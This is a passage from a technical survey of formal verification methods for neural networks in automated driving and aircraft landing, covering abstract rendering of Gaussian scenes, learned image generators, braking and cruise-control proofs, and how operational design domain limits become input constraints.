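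3. **Depth ordering.** It sorts the Gaussians by depth, because near ones hide distant ones.
4. **Blending.** Each Gaussian adds its colour, multiplied by its opacity and by the share of light that the Gaussians in front of it let through.

Li and colleagues' program, AbstractSplat, replaces the single camera position with a range. It then computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the four steps, passing the bounds from one step to the next much as a verifier passes them through the layers of a network.

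Matrix inversion was one of two operations that needed special treatment, because it involves a division, and the bounds become very wide if the divisor can come close to zero. AbstractSplat instead adds up a series of products and bounds the remainder. In one example, this reduced the width of the result from 1.22 to 0.70, close to the 0.66 that Li and colleagues found by sampling.

Depth ordering causes trouble when camera movement leaves the order uncertain. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, a follow-up with the same main title, give an example with two white Gaussians of opacity 0.8 and 0.5. If the first is in front, the pixel's brightness is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The reverse order gives the same brightness, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. But a program that bounds the front and back places separately allows either Gaussian in both places, and it gives the pixel a range of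 0.6 to 1.2, whose upper end is brighter than white. AbstractSplat avoids this by checking which Gaussian in each pair is in front.

The result is two images, one with the lowest value each pixel can take and one with the highest. Every image from the permitted range of camera positions lies between them.

### How tight the bounds are

Li and colleagues say their program handles scenes of up to 750,000 Gaussians, although their largest test scene, an airport, contains 878,217. The images are small, at most 200 by 200 pixels. They report that the program runs 2 to 14 times as fast as the only earlier method, which Habeeb and colleagues designed for scenes made of triangles and which lets the camera move but not turn. The individual timings give a slightly wider range, from 1.3 times as fast (84 seconds instead of 110) to 17 times (104 seconds instead of 29 minutes).

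To measure tightness, they average the colour difference between the upper and lower images over all pixels. A value of 0 means the bounds coincide, and 1.73, the square root of 3, means every pixel can be anything from black to white. They compare this average with the range found by rendering images from random camera positions, which can only underestimate the true range.

| Scene | Camera range | Computed gap | Sampled gap | Time |
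|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road with trees | 2 m along one axis | 0.27 | 0.06 | 4 min |
| Road with trees | 10 m along one axis | 0.41 | 0.18 | 82 min |
| Airport | 0.5 m in every direction | 0.64 | 0.07 | 20 min |
| Airport | 0.06° of rotation | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 min |
| Garden | 5 cm along one axis | 1.10 | 0.08 | 5 min |

The computed gaps in the table are 2 to 20 times the sampled ones. In most tests, at least one pixel could take any colour. The older triangle method often gave a smaller average gap for the same movement (0.14 instead of 0.32 in one case), although its bounds on the worst pixel were usually looser. Cutting the camera range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes longer. The scene model also affects the bounds, because long, thin Gaussians make the matrix inverse unstable. Li and colleagues retrained one scene to avoid them and obtained much tighter bounds.

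Moving the camera does not change the road, so a reconstructed scene still has only one curve radius and one lane width. However, AbstractSplat can vary the scene itself, and in one test Li and colleagues let two trees move by up to 1 m. A range of road curvatures κ could be included in the same way, by shifting each Gaussian sideways by κz²/2, where z is its distance ahead in metres. This shift is linear in κ, so it suits the method, but at 50 m it would be up to 2.5 m in each direction. Li and colleagues did not test this.

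### Adding the perception network

Ji and colleagues connected these bounds to three perception networks: a classifier, an object detector, and a pose estimator, which calculates the camera's position relative to an object. They cut each camera range into small pieces, computed the two bounding images for every piece and passed them to a verifier. For comparison, they also sampled images from each piece and checked the network's answers. These are the results for Gaussian scenes:

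| Task | Object | Pieces proved correct | Pieces correct in sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | aeroplane | 74.5% | 96.0% |
| Classification | car | 76.7% | 96.3% |
| Classification | truck | 31.9% | 71.8% |
| Detection | aeroplane | 51.4% | 81.5% |
| Detection | truck | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| Pose estimation | aeroplane | 23.3% | 52.4% |
| Pose estimation | truck | 22.2% | 37.6% |

The detector is "correct" if it always reports an object with a confidence above a set threshold. In the pieces that passed sampling but not verification, either the network makes a rare error that the samples missed or the bounds are too loose for a proof.

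The method takes a lot of computing time. In the aeroplane classification task, the camera circled the aeroplane at a distance of 40 m, and Ji and colleagues cut the circle into 62,832 pieces, each 4 mm long. The calculation took 19 hours, or 1.1 seconds per piece. If a braking network needed pieces of the same size, covering every position of a car in a strip of road 1 m wide and 20 m long would take 1.25 million pieces and 16 days of computing, even if the camera never turned and the road never changed. The pieces have to be so small partly because the method bounds each pixel independently, which Ji and colleagues list as a limitation. The region that reaches the network is therefore again a box.

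They also assume that the reconstructed scene matches reality. For the airport, they report a reconstruction quality of 18.8 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 29 brightness steps per pixel. For the aeroplane, the typical error is 10 steps. Most current verifiers could not handle an input region enlarged to allow for errors of that size. *QuantileGS* (2026) instead derives statistical bounds on the colour errors of Gaussian scenes seen from new viewpoints. These bounds hold with a chosen probability, so any claim about the real scene that relies on them is also statistical, even if the proof about the network is exact.

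### Landing and taxiing

Aircraft landing suits these methods better than driving, because engineers already describe its domain as a range of camera poses. *LARD* (2023), a runway detection dataset, defines a landing approach cone by three position and three orientation parameters for the aircraft. The distance to the aiming point on the runway ranges from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km), the descent angle from 2.2° to 3.8°, and the sideways angle up to 4° in either direction. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) uses this cone as the ODD of a landing system.

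*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised the ranges because the first version included unrealistic approaches. The distance now runs from 280 m to 6 km before the runway threshold and the descent angle from 1.8° to 5.2°, while the sideways angle can be up to 3°. The reference points also changed, so the angles in the two versions are not directly comparable. The aircraft may pitch between 15° down and 5° up. It may roll by up to 30° at the far end of the approach, but only by up to 10° in the last 2.5 km.

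A renderer can use this domain without further translation, since any six permitted numbers determine a view. The domain is still very large. The dataset's images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60°. Varying the pitch alone across its permitted range moves the runway by about 310 pixels in these images, while a runway 40 m wide is only six pixels across at 6 km.

Even here, the pose does not fully determine the image. Bougacha and colleagues generated images of the same poses from five sources, including satellite maps and flight simulators. The runway corners differed by several metres between sources, so they had to be measured separately in each. A detector trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane worked well on X-Plane and poorly on the other four. A proof that uses one renderer therefore gives little assurance about the others, or about a real camera. The dataset also covers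 only ideal weather and runways with painted threshold markings.

Differences between sources also blur the edge of the domain, because the same pose can be just inside the cone in one source and just outside it in another. Bougacha and colleagues therefore label a band around the cone as "Extended ODD". A detector trained without this band found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in it, and one trained with it found 7,808. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that the limits of a system's ODD do not always match the limits that matter in its data. As with the rain limit, the range for the proof should extend somewhat beyond the ODD.

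An exact camera model is possible if the image contains only flat markings. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) reduces the runway to two line segments in a black-and-white image. Perspective involves dividing by depth, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. To avoid the division, the paper describes the aircraft's position by the pixel coordinates of the segments' endpoints instead of in metres. Drawing the lines is piecewise linear in these coordinates, so the paper writes the camera as a small ReLU network with hand-set weights and joins it to the network that steers the aircraft.

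In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) extend the idea to any flat object made of polygons, such as a stop sign or a taxiway marking. They use the model to train networks that estimate the camera's pose with a guaranteed maximum error. The guarantee holds only if the whole object is visible, clearly different poses produce different images, and the real image differs from the computed one by no more than a set number of pixels. For taxiing, the domain is mainly the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. Such a model can draw the markings, though other researchers have trained image generators to produce the whole view.

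Lane markings are flat too, so the same approach could produce exact black-and-white images of them for every permitted curvature and lane width. That would help to verify a lane-keeping network, but a braking network has to recognise cars, which aren't flat and come in many shapes.

### Scenery without a fixed shape

All these methods start from known shapes, but many scenery attributes describe only a kind of appearance. ISO lists lane markings as clear, blurred, temporary or absent, includes grass and snowbanks among its road edges, and counts dense foliage as a type of zone. It leaves developers to define the quality of signs. ODDs may also mention buildings or vegetation. No finite set of measurements describes every tree that could stand beside a motorway, so there is no range of numbers to give to a renderer. Santa Cruz and colleagues group everything except the target object as "clutter",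 whose geometry is unknown.

If "blurred lane marking" means worn paint, an engineer can partly translate it by letting each pixel on the marking vary between the brightness of asphalt and that of fresh paint. Bounding the pixels independently does little harm here, because the area is small and paint can wear away in almost any pattern. The same method fails for vegetation. Letting every pixel of the verge vary freely would also add parked cars, pedestrians and road signs to the input region, and a network could pass verification only if it ignored the verge.

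Reconstructing real scenes avoids the need to define vegetation, because each model contains the trees that were photographed. But each model covers only one place, and only until the trees grow or a road crew repaints the markings. If one model covers 200 m of road, 1,000 km of motorway needs 5,000 models. With the 36 combinations of sun and cloud chosen for the sun line, that makes 180,000 scenes, each with its own range of camera positions. A developer could manage this for a shuttle bus on a short fixed route, but the sample ODD permits any motorway that meets its limits, including those not yet built.

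## Using a learned image generator when there is no formula

No short formula describes wet asphalt, glare or roadside trees, but engineers can train a neural network to generate the camera's images and then verify it together with the network under test. This learned image generator, called a perception surrogate, replaces the sensor map h during verification.

### Joining the generator to the network

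Write the generator as g(s, z). The state s contains the quantities that change as the vehicle moves, such as the distance to the car ahead. The vector z contains the hidden factors, meaning whatever else makes two images of the same state differ, such as the light. The method has four steps:

1. Collect images from a camera or a simulator and record the state for each.
2. Train g to produce a fitting image for any state.
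3. Feed the output of g into the network f under test, so that the two form one larger network, f(g(s, z)).
4. Give the verifier a range for every number in s and z, and ask whether the output satisfies P throughout.

The image becomes an intermediate layer. With one distance and four hidden factors, the input region is a five-dimensional box, however many pixels the image has. Every pixel depends on the same five numbers, so the verifier can track how pixels change together. Abstract rendering loses this information because it bounds each pixel separately.

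Most early generators were trained as generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from recorded ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as recorded. In a conditional GAN (cGAN), both networks also receive the state, so the generator has to produce an image that matches the state. Random numbers, drawn anew for each image, represent the hidden factors, and the generator learns to turn them into plausible variation.

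### From taxiing to emergency braking

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used this method on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. The state consists of the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading error. They took 10,000 images of a 200 m stretch of one runway in the flight simulator X-Plane, reduced them to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and shifted each image's brightness to average 0.5. Two noise inputs were meant to capture differences such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

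The proof covers a whole taxi run, in which each image affects the steering and the steering affects the next image. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells, each 17 cm by 0.47°. For each cell, they used a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering commands across all its states and all noise values, then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this showed that an aircraft anywhere on the runway, with a heading error of up to 10°, reaches the area around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. For some starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, the analysis could not rule out the aircraft leaving the runway.

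Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) moved on to emergency braking, a task close to that of the sample ODD, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. A car approaches a stationary vehicle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the network sets the brake 20 times a second. The generator takes the distance and four noise inputs, each between −0.01 and 0.01, and produces a 32-by-32-pixel image. The property to verify is that the car stops before it reaches the stationary vehicle.

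They divided distance and speed into 100 by 100 cells, and analysing one step at a time proved none of them safe. For example, a car almost 60 m from the obstacle and moving at less than 0.3 m/s travels at most 1.5 cm in one step. This can take it into the next cell, and the analysis then continues from the whole of that cell, which is 60 cm long. After about a hundred steps, the car's possible positions in the analysis extend to the obstacle.

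To reduce this error, Cai and colleagues joined two or three copies of the generator, the braking network and the equations of motion into one network, so that they rounded to whole cells less often. They proved 384 cells safe with two copies and 2,669 with three. Simulations found collisions starting from 3,463 other cells, leaving 3,868 undecided. With more than three copies, the combined network was too large to be practical.

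They also found that setting the brake only 10 times a second reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4%, because the car moves further in each step. The number of cells with collisions rose by 1.7%, so a change that makes a system easier to verify can also make it slightly less safe.

### What a range of noise means

To prove something about an ODD's sun elevation range of 10° to 60°, an engineer needs the corresponding range of the generator's input z. If z is a noise input, there is no way to find that range. Suppose the training images differ only in sun elevation, spread evenly from 0° to 90°, and the generator has one noise input z between −1 and 1. One generator might learn to show an elevation of 45 + 45z degrees, and another 90|z| degrees. Both produce every elevation equally often, so training against the discriminator favors neither.

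A proof for z between −0.8 and 0.8 then covers elevations from 9° to 81° with the first generator, but from 0° to 72° with the second. If z lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the first generator covers a range less than one degree wide around 45°, and the second covers less than one degree above the horizon. In practice, each noise input may affect light, clouds and road surface at once, and nobody has a formula for the relationship. Retraining the same generator can also change that relationship.

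Researchers often choose the noise range for reasons that have little to do with the real world. Katz and colleagues trained with noise between −1 and 1 but verified only from −0.8 to 0.8, because images near the ends of the range contained artefacts. The narrower range excluded 36% of the possible noise values. If only excluded values produced faded centrelines, for example, the proof does not cover faded centrelines.

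In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise noise for a different reason. They argue that its range has to be wide because it has no physical meaning, so the verifier has to consider many images that the camera would never produce. They trained a generator without noise that produces exactly one image for each state. On a braking task, the verifier's bounds on the safety margin were about a quarter as wide as with a cGAN.

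However, their system model assumes that the state alone determines the image. This works for a simulator with fixed weather, but a car 30 m ahead looks different at noon and at sunset. With one image per state, the proof covers only one lighting condition, and the query has no variable for the sun conditions listed in an ODD.

### Making the sun's altitude an input

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the hidden factors but gives them physical meaning. In its colour model for emergency braking, z is a single number, the sun's altitude above the horizon, from 0° to 90°. The sample ODD calls this angle sun elevation, so its limit translates directly into the constraint 10 ≤ z ≤ 60.

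The training images come from CARLA, a driving simulator. Akinwande and colleagues recorded 240 approaches to an obstacle in one virtual town, which gave 13,056 frames. They sampled a new sun altitude for each approach and stored it with the frames. They trained the model on 150 of the approaches, used 40 to monitor the training and kept 50 for the final test. The model learns to reproduce each frame from its state and sun altitude, without a discriminator. Training takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

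The model is tiny, with 28,591 parameters. Its first layer turns the state into a coarse grid of 4 by 4 points, and three further stages each double the resolution, up to 32 by 32 pixels. The sun's altitude enters only near the end, where it uniformly rescales and shifts each of eight intermediate images and then each colour channel. The rescaling multiplies two unknowns, one depending on the state and the other on the sun, and the verifier encloses each product between linear bounds. The other layers are all types that verifiers commonly handle.

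This design keeps the position of objects tied to the state, but it also limits how the sun can affect the image. For a given distance, changing the sun's altitude only changes how strongly the model mixes eight fixed patterns. This can darken the road or fade a shadow in and out, but it cannot move the edge of a shadow smoothly across the lane, as a rising sun would.

The verifier also allows the sun's altitude to take a new value at every step, so the proof covers runs in which the sun jumps from the horizon to the zenith within a twentieth of a second. In a real 12-second run, the altitude changes by at most 0.05°. The proof is still valid with these extra runs, but they make it harder to obtain.

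### Image quality

Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with test frames using two measures. The first is the root-mean-square error over all pixels, given here in brightness steps. The second is structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images.

| Task | Generator | Parameters | Error (steps) | Structural similarity |
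|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 10 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Akinwande and colleagues | 231,000 | 8 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 47 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 30,000 | 43 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | Cai and colleagues | 3,860,000 | 49 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 29,000 | 30 | 0.823 |

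The new models did better on every task, but the comparison favours them in the braking tasks. The test frames come from the same set of simulator runs as the new models' training frames, whereas the training data of the older braking generators is unpublished. The colour model was also given the correct sun altitude for each frame, while the noise inputs of the older generators stayed at the middle of their range. Searching for the noise values that best match each frame would have made the comparison fairer.

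An error of 30 steps is still large. Part of the reason may be that frames with the same distance and sun altitude can differ in other ways, for example in the stretch of road behind the obstacle. The model has no input for these differences, so training pulls each pixel towards a typical value. The generated images therefore lack this variation, and the proof does not cover it.

### Verification results for braking

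For the verification, Akinwande and colleagues kept the 10,000 cells of the braking benchmark and first simulated thousands of runs from each cell to look for collisions. For the remaining cells, they calculated bounds forwards in time and cut the cells into smaller pieces where the bounds were too loose. Where this failed, they worked backwards from the collision, calculating which states could lead to it and checking whether the car could reach any of them.

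| Generator | Verification by | Verified | Collision found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, four noise inputs | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, four noise inputs | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, sun altitude | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The greyscale benchmark is now fully resolved. Backward analysis made the largest difference, accounting for 3,774 of the verified cells. This result uses Cai and colleagues' older generator, whose noise inputs don't correspond to any ODD attribute. It shows that verifiers can handle the method over long runs, but it doesn't support claims about light or weather.

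The colour result does support such a claim for sun altitudes from 0° to 90° in the simulated scene, but it is incomplete. Of the 1,825 unresolved cells, 1,822 have not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

Most of the collisions are weak evidence of a fault in the network. In the benchmark's equations of motion, full braking slows the car by 7.9 m/s every second, so a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop. In roughly 3,300 of the 10,000 cells, at least one starting state is too close for full braking to prevent a collision. That leaves about 150 of the 3,464 greyscale cells in which the control system is at fault. An ODD removes many of the unavoidable collisions, since the sample limit of 70 km/h excludes about a third of the speeds in the benchmark.

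The program calculates its bounds with 32-bit numbers, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the bounds allow for rounding errors. They replaced the benchmark's original image-reading network, which uses attention layers, with a smaller convolutional one. In a separate test limited to 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the convolutional network.

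### The generator benchmark in VNN-COMP

Generators have also become a standard test for verification software. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Cai, Bak and a colleague contributed. Each network combines a generator of road images with a discriminator that also estimates the distance to the car in the image. The networks take the requested distance and four noise values as inputs, and have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters.

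Each query allows a small range for each input and tests whether the estimated distance stays within a slightly wider range around the requested one. If the generator receives a distance of 20 m, for instance, the discriminator should estimate that the car is about 20 m away. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each answered all 21 queries, with 9 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Three other tools answered between 16 and 19. One of these, SobolBox, relies on sampling, so its 9 "verified" answers are not proofs.

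A second benchmark joins the taxiing generator of Katz and colleagues to the steering network. Six of the seven tools answered all 60 queries. Both benchmarks were also in the 2026 contest, where Ladner and colleagues list them in the regular track.

Single queries over small ranges are therefore routine, even for large generators. The braking study took hundreds of GPU-hours because it covered wide ranges over runs of up to 12 seconds. The contest also doesn't test whether the images are realistic. A counterexample can mean that the generator placed the car at the wrong distance or that the discriminator gave the wrong output for a correct image. A proof shows only that the two networks, which were trained on the same images, agree with each other.

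### The distance between generated and real images

Every result so far applies only to images a generator can produce. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with a cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. This limitation is serious because a generator is most likely to get rare images wrong, such as a car half hidden by glare, and a braking network is most likely to fail on those same images.

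As with the fog formula, a proof about the generator applies to the camera only if it includes an allowance δ for the largest pixel error, here the largest difference between the camera image and the closest image that any permitted z can produce. In the colour braking model, the root-mean-square error is 30 steps, so some pixels must be wrong by at least that much. Many proofs already fail in current verifiers with an allowance of 8 steps. The 30 steps also measure only the error relative to CARLA's images, and the difference between CARLA and a real camera adds further error.

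Katz and colleagues made the first attempt to measure the gap. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the closest image that the generator could produce. They found that one of their two candidate generators drew the runway only as it looks between two centreline dashes. A proof with this generator would not have covered the network's behaviour when a dash is in view. The measure helps choose between generators, but it uses the training images, so it cannot reveal what is missing from the training data.

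Pixel differences can also be misleading, because a small error on the car ahead matters more than a large one in the sky. Geng and colleagues therefore also give the control network a real and a generated image of the same state and measure how much its commands differ. (Their "real" images come from simulators too.) On the braking task, where commands range from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.025 with their generator and 0.123 with a cGAN. They also ran complete drives with both kinds of image. The states differed on average by 4.5% of their range with their generator and by 5.3% with the cGAN, a much smaller improvement than for the commands.

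Part of this agreement comes from the training, which penalises differences in the network's commands and gives extra weight to the pixels that influence them. Geng and colleagues found that if the penalty is very strong, the generator fits the control network but reproduces the image less well. A generator trained this way is specific to one version of the control network, and a developer who retrains that network should at least measure the gap again.

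These figures are averages, whereas a proof needs the largest possible difference. A statistical bound is more realistic to obtain. Suppose an engineer runs the braking network on 50 independent test drives and finds that its distance estimates for real and generated images never differ by more than 1 m. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 6% of similar drives would exceed this difference. The engineer could then repeat the proof, allowing a further 1 m of error in every distance estimate. The result would hold for at least 94% of drives, with 95% confidence, if the test drives are representative of the ODD. Reducing the 6% to 0.1% would take about 3,000 drives, none with a difference above 1 m. Geng and colleagues propose a statistical bound on the difference between whole drives, but leave it to future work.

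The geometric camera model of Santa Cruz and colleagues avoids training errors altogether, but only for flat objects.

Using generators to find faults has better support than using them to prove that there are none. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in learned world models also occur in physical systems. An engineer can check a suspected failure by recreating the scene on a test track, but this doesn't work for a proof that no failure exists, because the proof covers images that nobody has looked at.

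### What this adds to the sample ODD

Sun elevation is the only environmental attribute that this line of work has turned into an explicit physical input. The images have 1,024 pixels, about a thousandth of what a modern camera records. For the sun line of the sample ODD, a model with sun elevation as an input would cover every angle between 10° and 60° in one query, while separate base scenes cover only the angles the engineer picked. But the model of Akinwande and colleagues has no input for the sun's compass direction or for clouds, so the base scenes would still have to cover those.

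Other attributes could become inputs in the same way if every training image has a measured value for them. Sun altitude is easy because the simulator sets it in degrees. CARLA sets rain on a unitless scale from 0 to 100, so a model trained on that scale would have a rain input but no value that corresponds to 2.5 mm/h. Recordings from real roads could provide rain values in mm/h, but someone would have to measure the rain, the water on the road and the state of the windscreen for each image.

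## Constraining vehicles, pedestrians and other moving agents

The learned generators for emergency braking show a road with one stationary vehicle on it, while the sample ODD allows up to 20 vehicles per km of lane, most of them moving. BSI's 2020 taxonomy lists five attributes for traffic:

- density of agents
- volume of traffic
- flow rate
- type of agent
- presence of special vehicles, such as ambulances

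The automated vehicle's own speed is a separate attribute. Parked vehicles count as traffic, and agent types include animals and vulnerable road users. BSI's revised guide adds attributes for the types of motor vehicles and vulnerable road users.

Whether a limit on traffic can become an input constraint depends on what the network takes as input. Many automated vehicles use one network to find objects in the sensor data and another to decide how to drive, given a list of the objects' positions and speeds. The speed of the car ahead is a single input to the second network, so a limit on that speed is a bound on that input. A camera network receives the car as a patch of pixels and has no speed input to bound.

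### Networks that receive positions and speeds

Verification began with networks of the second kind. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, is an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five measured inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes one of its properties, that the network must not report "no conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This condition on the other aircraft translates into one interval for each input.

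Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind another, is the closest equivalent on the road. A typical network has the five inputs below. The limits suit the sample ODD in dry weather:

| Input | Constraint | Origin of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Set speed s | 0 ≤ s ≤ 19.4 m/s | ODD (70 km/h) |
| Time gap to keep | 1.4 s | system setting |
| Own speed v | 0 ≤ v ≤ 19.4 m/s | ODD (70 km/h) |
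| Gap d | 0 ≤ d ≤ 150 m | assumed sensor range |
| Relative speed r | −v ≤ r ≤ 36.1 − v | car ahead drives forwards, at 130 km/h or less |

The ODD supplies only the speed limits, and the engineer has to choose the rest. The last row links two inputs because the speed of the car ahead is v + r. If each input had only its own range, r could be anywhere from −19.4 to 36.1 m/s, and 35% of the resulting box of (v, r) pairs would be impossible under these assumptions. For example, one corner of the box has the automated car standing still while the car ahead reverses towards it at 70 km/h.

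*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) verified a cruise control network with five layers of 20 units. At the start, the car is 59 to 62 m behind another and travels at 30 to 30.5 m/s (108 to 110 km/h), well above the sample ODD's limit. The car ahead then brakes with a commanded deceleration of 5 m/s². The gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 s, or 52 m in total at 30 m/s.

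The verification covered the next five seconds for six ranges of the lead car's starting speed, each 1 m/s wide. With simplified equations of motion, the gap stayed above the required distance when the lead car started at 27 m/s or more, and each of these proofs took about 10 seconds. The gap fell below that distance, which does not mean that the cars collided, in the three ranges from 24 to 27 m/s. With a small friction term added to the equations, it fell below the distance in all six ranges, although the input bounds had not changed. The result shows that a proof over time depends on a model of the vehicle as much as a proof about images depends on a model of the camera.

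Verifiers have since become much faster. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) certified a cruise control benchmark over 50 time steps in half a second. The other tools that succeeded took 10 to 111 seconds.

### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that covers only five seconds of driving leaves most of a motorway journey unverified. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) removes the time limit in two steps. It first uses a theorem prover to establish from which states the car can still avoid a collision, and which accelerations keep it in such a state. A network verifier then checks that the network chooses one of these accelerations in every such state. If it does, each decision leaves the car in a state from which it can still avoid a collision, however long the journey lasts.

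The input region for this query has a curved edge. If the car ahead keeps a constant speed and the automated car can brake at b m/s², it can avoid a collision only if

d ≥ r²/(2b) when r is negative.

A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs a gap of 38 m to stop behind a stationary vehicle from 70 km/h. The engineer has to exclude shorter gaps, because no network could prevent a collision there. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the boundary of the excluded region is curved, but most verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues combine linear approximations with exact calculations near the curve. Their verifier found regions of counterexamples in a cruise control network, which they then retrained.

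In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) fill the region with boxes that stay clear of the curve. The boxes cover about 96% of the safe states in which the car is closing in and the gap is at most 100 m. When verification fails, their program changes the controller's commands in the cells responsible and verifies it again. The program repaired all five of their controllers and certified them for unlimited time. This took about 2 seconds per controller when they gave it the curve and 19 seconds when it had to compute the unavoidable collisions itself.

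### Assumptions about other drivers

Both proofs assume that the car ahead never changes speed. Under that assumption, a car following it at the same speed needs no gap, which is wrong if the driver ahead might brake.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, let the other car accelerate or brake at any rate up to 5 m/s². In one of their settings, the automated car can rely on braking at only 3 m/s². If u is the speed of the car ahead, the gap must then exceed

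v²/(2·3) − u²/(2·5).

Suppose both cars travel at 70 km/h, and the car in front brakes at 5 m/s² while the automated car behind it brakes at 3 m/s². To avoid a collision, the automated car needs a gap of 25 m if it brakes immediately, and 45 m if it first continues at the same speed for a second. The ODD specifies neither braking rate, yet both affect which states the proof can cover.

Prebet and colleagues did not obtain a proof for either of their two networks. For the first, the verifier spent 3.6 hours listing 14,917 regions of counterexamples. They simulated one starting state from each region and found 538 crashes in ordinary simulated traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. The drivers in the training simulator rarely braked hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to respond.

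The second network, trained with more emergency stops, completed 1,000 simulated runs behind a braking car without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and simulations from these regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. In 40 of these cases, even an immediate emergency stop ended in a crash because the simulator's time steps were too coarse. Almost all the crashes caused by the network itself still occurred with finer steps.

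### A variable number of vehicles

A network has a fixed number of inputs, but the number of nearby vehicles changes. The networks of Prebet and colleagues have five slots, one for the automated car and four for other vehicles. Each slot holds a presence indicator, two positions and two speeds, for a total of 25 inputs. The indicator is 1 if the slot describes a vehicle and 0 if it is empty, in which case the other four values are placeholders.

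A vehicle is either present or absent, so its indicator can only be 0 or 1, and the verifier should not be given the whole range between them. The input region is a union of cases, with a separate query for each possible combination of occupied and empty slots. If the software fills the slots in order, four slots need five queries, for zero to four other vehicles. If any slot can be empty, they need 16. If each vehicle can also be one of three types, four occupied slots alone have 81 combinations.

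If the software sorts the vehicles by distance, the region also needs the linear constraints d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ d₃ ≤ d₄. Without them, the region contains all 24 orderings of any four different vehicles, and the verifier might report a counterexample in any of the 23 that the network never receives.

Prebet and colleagues also assume that, starting with the car directly ahead, each vehicle is slower than the one in front of it. This ensures that the car directly ahead can avoid hitting the car in front of it. But it also excludes the tail of a traffic jam, which a motorway system will certainly encounter, because the vehicles further ahead are slower there.

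Physical units must also be converted to the network's input scale. These networks take the automated car's speed divided by 80 m/s, so the ODD's 70 km/h becomes an upper bound of 0.243. The positions of other vehicles are measured relative to the automated car and divided by 200 m. Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between quantities in the real problem and numbers at a network's input the embedding gap. A few divisions close this gap for an object list, but closing it for a camera requires the whole sensor map.

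The list can still omit vehicles that are on the road. It has no slot for a fifth nearby vehicle, and it leaves out any vehicle that the object detector misses. A proof about the planner covers only correct lists, or lists with errors up to a stated size, so showing that the lists are correct requires separate evidence.

### Density and flow

The sample ODD's limit of 20 vehicles per km permits gaps much shorter than the mean, so a lower bound on d close to the mean gap would exclude traffic that the ODD allows. At the limit, the mean spacing is 50 m from one front bumper to the next, which leaves a mean gap of 45 m if every car is 5 m long. But 20 such cars with 5 m between them form a queue 195 m long, and if the rest of the kilometre is empty, the density is still 20 vehicles per km.

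The density limit therefore puts no lower bound on any single gap. It bounds the number of vehicles, so for a planner with enough slots it would become a limit on the sum of the presence indicators. With four slots for other vehicles, that sum can never reach 20, so the ODD entry has no effect on the query.

A limit on traffic density becomes a limit on spacing when vehicles are counted over a short enough stretch of lane. If no 50 m stretch may contain more than one front bumper, the bumpers must be at least 50 m apart. A developer who wants a minimum spacing should specify it directly. But the vehicle would then leave its ODD whenever another driver moved into the gap, which could happen every few minutes on a busy motorway.

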